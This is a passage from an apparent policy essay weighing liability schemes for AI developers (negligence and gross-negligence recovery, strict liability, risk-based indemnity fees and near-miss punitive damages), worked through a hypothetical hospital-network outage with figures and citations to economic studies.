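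For the hospital outage, the state should start with the lump sum, because a developer that has just shut down hundreds of hospitals is a bad credit risk. It should accept shares or installments only in place of assets that would fetch little in a quick sale, such as the models and software. Suppose the developer hands over $20 billion in cash and sale proceeds, and the state takes nonvoting shares in the reorganized company instead of forcing it to sell its software for $5 billion. The uncompensated victims should get their $5 billion from the cash, because they need the money now and the state can more easily wait to find out what the shares are worth.

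## Testing whether the threat of recovery makes developers more careful

A developer has a financial reason to be careful only if being careful costs less than what it expects to pay for being careless. Suppose the company behind the hospital agent could spend $55 million a year on a permanent team to test every update on simulated hospital networks. This would cut the yearly chance of the $40 billion outage from 0.4 percent to 0.2 percent. That saves society an average of $80 million a year (0.2 percent of $40 billion), so the developer ought to hire the team.

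These figures are hypothetical, as are the developer's $25 billion of collectable assets and the chances of recovery below. Nobody knows how likely such an outage is or how much testing would help, but the arithmetic shows what a threat of recovery has to achieve.

### What the threat is worth

Assume first that a developer with the testing team never repays anything. A developer without it expects to pay 0.4 percent × $25 billion × *q* a year, or $100 million × *q*, where *q* is the chance that the state can show the required fault, prove it in court and enforce the judgment. The developer hires the testers if that expected bill exceeds $55 million, which happens when *q* is above 0.55.

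Under a negligence trigger, going without the testers would count as fault, because they cost less than the harm they prevent. If the state has an 80 percent chance of proving its case and a 75 percent chance of then suing successfully for the full $25 billion, *q* is 0.6. Under a gross negligence trigger, there might be only a 40 percent chance that a court would consider going without the testers an extreme departure from reasonable care. If the state's chance of proving its case also drops to 50 percent, and its chance of then suing successfully stays at 75 percent, *q* falls to 0.15.

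| When the state recovers | Expected yearly bill without testers | Expected yearly bill with testers | Saving from care | Does the developer spend $55 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After negligence (*q* = 0.6) | $60 million | $0 | $60 million | Yes |
| After gross negligence (*q* = 0.15) | $15 million | $0 | $15 million | No |
| Always, regardless of fault | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |

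In the last row, the developer faces the largest bill but still doesn't hire the testers. Because it must always repay, hiring them only halves its chance of losing $25 billion, which is worth $50 million a year. Under the negligence rule, hiring them removes the bill altogether.

The second row is a problem for anyone who prefers gross negligence as the trigger because it is fairer to developers. Adding a smaller fixed repayment for ordinary negligence would help only a little. If the state could collect $5 billion when it proved negligence but not gross negligence, the threat would grow from $15 million to $24 million.

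Raising *q* would do more. Suppose the statute defined gross negligence to include failing to test for an obvious danger, so that going without the testers met the definition 90 percent of the time, and better record-keeping raised the chance of proof to 80 percent. With the same 75 percent chance of enforcement, *q* would be 0.54, just too low to make the developer hire the testers. If an independent recovery body raised the chance of enforcement to 85 percent, *q* would rise to 0.61, which would be enough.

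Even the weak version of the threat can lead developers to take cheap precautions. At a *q* of 0.15, the threat is worth $15 million, more than the $5 million that the two extra weeks of testing in the memo case would have cost.

### Why limited assets weaken the threat

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000. The AI developer likewise treats a $40 billion outage as a $25 billion one. If it could repay the full $40 billion and always had to, the testers would be worth $80 million to it, the same as they are worth to society, and it would hire them.

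Shavell found that under strict liability, a party with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises gradually as its assets grow. Under negligence, care jumps to the right level once assets pass a threshold, which is lower than the harm the party could cause. In the AI example, if recovery were certain, a developer would need $27.5 billion of assets before strict liability made it hire the testers, but only $13.75 billion under negligence.

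This advantage of a negligence rule depends on courts recognizing when a developer has been careful. Suppose that hindsight led courts to blame a developer with a testing team after one outage in five. That developer would then expect to pay $10 million a year (0.2 percent × 20 percent × $25 billion). Care would save it $50 million a year instead of $60 million, so it would no longer hire the testers. Wrongly blaming careful developers is therefore unfair and also reduces safety.

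It also depends on how the law treats causation. In the example, half of a careless developer's outages would have happened even with the testers. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan showed in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that if a negligent party pays only for the accidents that care would have prevented, negligence can lose all its advantage over strict liability. Here the careless developer's expected bill would be at most 0.2 percent of $25 billion, or $50 million, even if the state won every case it was entitled to win, so the developer would not hire the testers at any value of *q*.

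Often nobody could tell which outages the testers would have prevented. If the chance that they would have prevented any given outage were exactly 50 percent, a state that had to show they more likely than not would have prevented it would always lose. If the developer instead had to prove that the testers would have made no difference, it would always fail, and its expected bill would return to $100 million × *q*. So the burden of proof on causation can determine whether the threat has any effect.

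Limited assets also distort which precautions a company chooses. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce the damage from an outage from $40 billion to $30 billion. A developer that must repay regardless of fault has no financial reason to install the system, because it loses its entire $25 billion in assets either way. A fault-based rule can give it a reason, but only if courts treat failing to install the system as fault.

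In theory, a company with limited assets can even spend too much on care, because a court can't take money the company has already spent on safety. This effect is small when disasters are rare. With a 0.4 percent chance of an outage, for example, spending $55 million on testers would reduce the expected judgment by at most $220,000.

### What developers fear besides a judgment

The calculation assumes the developer cares only about what the state might collect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this leaves out too much, and cites a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also fear losing the company's future profits. A company may take more care than one with unlimited money would if an accident is the main threat to its survival, but even less care than its limited assets alone would predict if the main threat is running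 out of cash. A young AI company that loses billions a year while racing its competitors could easily be in the second situation.

Fear of losing business can make a developer careful even without a right of recovery. Suppose the outage would drive away customers worth $30 billion to the owners, whatever the courts did. Halving the chance of that loss is worth $60 million a year, so the developer would hire the testers anyway. But Trout expects market pressure to work better when the victims are the company's own customers than when they are strangers. A hospital can switch to another agent, but Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to cancel after the break-in.

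Trout was surprised to conclude that a shortage of assets was not the main reason large AI developers might neglect safety. Competition, overconfident founders and the high upfront cost of safety research seemed more important. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, and Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. But if it is right, it also counts against recourse, because a founder who would ignore $20 billion in a reserve account may ignore a 0.4 percent chance of losing $25 billion too.

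People often treat very small risks as zero, so a disaster expected once in 250 years is easy to dismiss. A manager who stays in the job for four years has only about a 1.6 percent chance of being there when it happens, but sees the cost of the testers in every annual budget.

### Evidence from pollution, oil wells and fuel tanks

The closest evidence on recovery comes from Superfund, the toxic waste program. The Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* ruling gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs, but it changed less in parts of the country where appeals courts already protected parents well. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this regional difference to compare subsidiaries before and after the ruling.

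Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, relative to subsidiaries whose parents did not. The subsidiaries seem to have spent less on pollution controls, since Akey and Appel found no evidence that production had changed. The increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, which fits the theory because their own assets would run out first, leaving an unprotected parent to pay.

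So companies respond when a government loses access to some of their money. But the study measured routine emissions, which companies can adjust every year. And because Superfund liability doesn't depend on fault, the result can't show whether a gross negligence trigger would work.

In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that after the law, small firms' environmental performance improved substantially and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some of the improvement therefore came from the riskiest businesses shrinking, and a similar requirement for AI might mean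 fewer small developers.

The second insurance study, from Michigan, is the best evidence on how a public backstop can affect safety. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring gas stations to show that they could pay for leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to cover the cost, and charged every station the same price regardless of how leaky its tanks were. The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its gasoline tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks.

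*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) followed individual stations over 14 years. After Michigan closed its fund, the share of its tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 percent relative to neighboring states, because owners closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before they failed. Over eight years, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. The comparison is fairly convincing because careful owners had not sorted themselves into private insurance, since any owner would have preferred the subsidized fund while it existed.

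The Michigan study supports the worry that a backstop makes people careless, but it provides less evidence about whether recourse would fix this. Michigan replaced its public fund with insurance prices that rewarded care before a leak, not with lawsuits afterward. Insurers could also inspect tanks and knew roughly how often old steel ones corroded, whereas no insurer knows as well how often an AI agent will bring down a hospital network.

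| Study | What changed | What happened | How it differs from recourse for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akey and Appel | Parent companies gained protection from cleanup costs | Toxic emissions rose 5 to 9 percent | Routine pollution; liability without fault |
| Boomhower | Texas drillers had to buy insurance | Small firms polluted less and produced less | Charged in advance; mostly affected small firms |
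| Yin and colleagues | Michigan replaced a flat-price public fund with private insurance | Leaks fell more than 20 percent | Charged in advance; insurers could check the tanks |

None of these studies fits AI closely, and the research on consumer products is less encouraging. Trout's review of it found that raising manufacturers' liability sometimes had little or no effect on safety.

Even a working AI scheme would be hard to evaluate. Ten developers observed for ten years would have an average of 0.4 outages in total without testers and 0.2 with them, so the most likely result in both cases would be no outages. Researchers would instead have to measure small incidents and precautions such as spending on tests and postponed releases.

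### Charging developers before anything happens

Trout's rival proposal is a mandatory indemnity program with a risk-based fee. Any developer training a model above a certain size would pay the government before each training run, and the government would cover the losses that private insurers could not. If the fee were accurate and covered the whole risk, the hospital developer would owe $160 million a year without the testers and $80 million with them. Spending $55 million on the testers would save it $80 million in fees, even if it had few assets and the state could never prove a case against it.

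To set the fee, the government would survey independent experts and the developers. It would pay respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the respondents as a group predicted. Respondents who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly too. A developer would still want a lower fee, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting the developer's fee. Trout proposes spending part of the revenue on safety research, with more public matching money for projects that many developers support.

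The best argument for the fee is that developers pay it regularly instead of only after a disaster. Unlike recourse, it is a cost that managers can't dismiss by assuming that the disaster will happen after they have left, and it makes optimistic founders pay according to other people's estimate of the risk.

But the fee encourages care only if it falls when a developer becomes more careful. Trout criticizes the old federal nuclear indemnity because its fee depended on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant safely. Yet the AI proposal recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A fee based on that alone would have the same flaw, because hiring the testers would not change it. The proposal also mentions individualized fees, which would be essential for encouraging care,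 but to set them the experts would need to know a lot about what each developer was doing.

Governments have a poor record of pricing risk. Trout's later article describes the US flood insurance program's trouble with pricing and notes that the terrorism program charges an essentially flat rate. Trout prefers a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Dattani, Trout and a third coauthor argue that such a mutual could enforce safety standards and have its members review one another's incidents, since all would have money at stake.

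Gabriel Weil, the Touro law professor who criticized the Illinois shield bill, makes a different objection. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he supported taxes on carbon but not on AI models in general. Every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but one AI model can be much more dangerous than another of the same size. Weil thinks courts will know much more about a model's danger after it has hurt someone.

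The two approaches can also work together, because recovery can punish carelessness that the people setting the fee could not see. If the experts noticed only half the benefit of the testers, the fee would fall by $40 million, which is too little to justify hiring them. A threat of recovery worth another $15 million, the amount under gross negligence, would bring the total to $55 million, equal to the cost of the testers.

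### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. When an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate, the court would ask how much worse it could have been and add punitive damages to reflect the risk of harms too large for any lawsuit to compensate. Weil would also apply strict liability to dangerous AI development.

In the hospital example, the developer cannot pay $15 billion of the $40 billion. At a 0.4 percent annual chance of an outage, that shortfall averages $60 million a year. Suppose that without testers the agent also causes a small outage, with $50 million of damage, about once every 20 years. Punitive damages of $1.2 billion for each small outage would also average $60 million a year, and the developer could afford them. If the testers also halved the chance of small outages, they would save the developer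 $30 million a year in punitive damages. Together with the $50 million they save under strict liability, that makes $80 million, which is enough for the developer to hire them.

Weil's rule has an advantage over pay-and-recover because the developer can face a large bill before anyone has suffered a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, so ordinary compensation for it would be small. Under Weil's rule, a court would have to consider what the same failure could have done to a power grid. The rule also doesn't require the government to know how to make AI safe, since the developer has to work that out.

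US law is a serious obstacle to Weil's approach. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similar misconduct, and the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards well above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable. The $1.2 billion in the example is 24 times the $50 million of actual damage. The approach would probably need a change in constitutional doctrine, or a legislature willing to test the doctrine's limits.

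Trout also doubts that juries could estimate the risk of a disaster that didn't happen, and argues that their awards would vary so widely that a developer might decide good lawyers were a better investment than safety. Weil told AXRP that juries' estimates don't have to be precise as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. That is a fair answer for a company that faces many such cases, but it is less convincing for one that may face a single near miss in 20 years and can spend several more years appealing the award.

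If small failures and large ones have different causes, a developer could stop the agent from causing the brief outages that lead to lawsuits without making a nine-day outage any less likely. Weil anticipates this and would put more of the punitive damages on cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. A court would then have to understand the technical connection between the two, which is hard with a new technology.

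Some developers don't believe AI could cause a catastrophe, so the threat of liability for one may not worry them. For this reason, Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance. A skeptical founder would then have to convince an insurer that the risk is low, and the insurer is likely to be more cautious because it would have to pay.

### Strict liability without a public fund

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, takes the simplest approach by imposing strict liability for every catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes. It covers harms that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, do more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The hospital outage would easily qualify. Every frontier developer in the model's history could owe the full amount. Independent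 companies that only used the model would owe nothing, and contracts limiting victims' claims would have no effect.

On the figures above, the bill would not give the developer enough reason to hire the testers. With or without them, the most it could pay is the $25 billion it has, so hiring them would save it only $50 million. The bill has no insurance or asset requirement that would change this. It lets a state attorney general seek civil penalties, with no fixed maximum when critical infrastructure is involved, but these would not deter a developer that would already lose everything it has.

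The threat of recovery works much better on a rich developer. A company able to pay the full $40 billion, as Alphabet or Microsoft could, would save $80 million and hire the testers. The Future of Life Institute's definition of a developer also includes a parent company that manages the development day to day, so a rich group could not easily avoid repayment by putting the model in a poor subsidiary.

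Strict liability can also stop a company from releasing a product that is too dangerous even when the company is careful. Suppose the agent is worth $90 million a year, all of it to the developer. Even with the testers, the agent costs society $135 million a year ($55 million for testing and $80 million in expected harm), so the developer shouldn't release it. But under a negligence trigger, the developer would hire the testers, owe nothing for the remaining risk and make $35 million. Under strict liability, its cheapest option costs $100 million, so it would keep the agent off the market. This is the best argument for the bill over any fault-based scheme, especially if nobody yet knows how to make powerful agents safe.

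The table assumes that each proposal works as its supporters intend and leaves out legal costs.

| Scheme | Developer's yearly saving from the testers | Does it hire them? | Victims receive after the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-and-recover for negligence | $60 million | Yes | $40 billion |
| Pay-and-recover for gross negligence | $15 million | No | $40 billion |
| Trout's fee, accurately priced | $80 million | Yes | $40 billion |
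| Weil's near-miss damages with strict liability, before any insurance | $80 million | Yes | $25 billion |
| The Future of Life Institute's bill | $50 million | No | $25 billion |

A legislature could combine the bill with a public fund that pays victims the missing $15 billion, but it would still have to deal with the developer's limited assets. Requiring every developer to hold at least $27.5 billion would be enough in the example, but it would shut out most startups. Shavell points out that an asset requirement also excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm from their activity but not for the worst accident.

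Compulsory insurance is less drastic. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends it together with strict liability capped well above what developers could pay themselves. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers cut back their work rather than make it safer. But Shavell showed that if insurers can't see how careful their customers are, a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care, which is worse than leaving it with its own limited assets at risk. If an insurer charged the hospital developer the same premium with or without the testers, the developer would have no financial reason to hire them.

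### Disasters that leave nobody to sue

The state's expected recovery depends on *q*, the chance of enforcing a claim, and on how much the developer has left. If a disaster destroys the courts, making *q* zero, or destroys the developer, wiping out the $25 billion, the state can expect to recover nothing, however strict the trigger or well drafted the statute.

The threat of recovery starts to fail well before that point. A developer that would lose everything in a $40 billion outage has no greater financial reason to prevent a $400 billion one. It may even neglect the larger danger if reducing the smaller one is cheaper and protects the same assets.

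Weil illustrated the extreme case on the AXRP podcast with a bet that has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50 percent chance of earning the company $100 billion. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, the expected loss to the world is $80 billion, even without counting future generations. The expected gain is only $50 billion, so the bet is bad for humanity. But for a company worth $1 trillion, the expected loss is only $1 million. Its executives would die too, which gives them a personal reason to refuse the bet, but a law that lets the state sue afterward does not strengthen that reason.

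Measures that apply before the disaster can at least address this risk. Trout's fee for that bet would be $80 billion if the experts agreed on the one-in-a-million chance. If their estimates differed by a factor of ten in either direction, the fee could be from $8 billion to $800 billion. Near-miss damages would have to raise the same $80 billion from whatever smaller accidents happened first. With ten such accidents, the developer would pay $8 billion for each on top of the actual damage. With only one, it would owe the full $80 billion at once, which would bankrupt most companies. If no smaller accident came before the disaster, the developer would pay no near-miss damages at all.

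Both measures also work only if somebody recognizes the danger in time. A laboratory might release a system that looked safe on all the available evidence and turned out not to be. Weil accepts that liability can't prevent that, and thinks no policy could, short of banning such systems.
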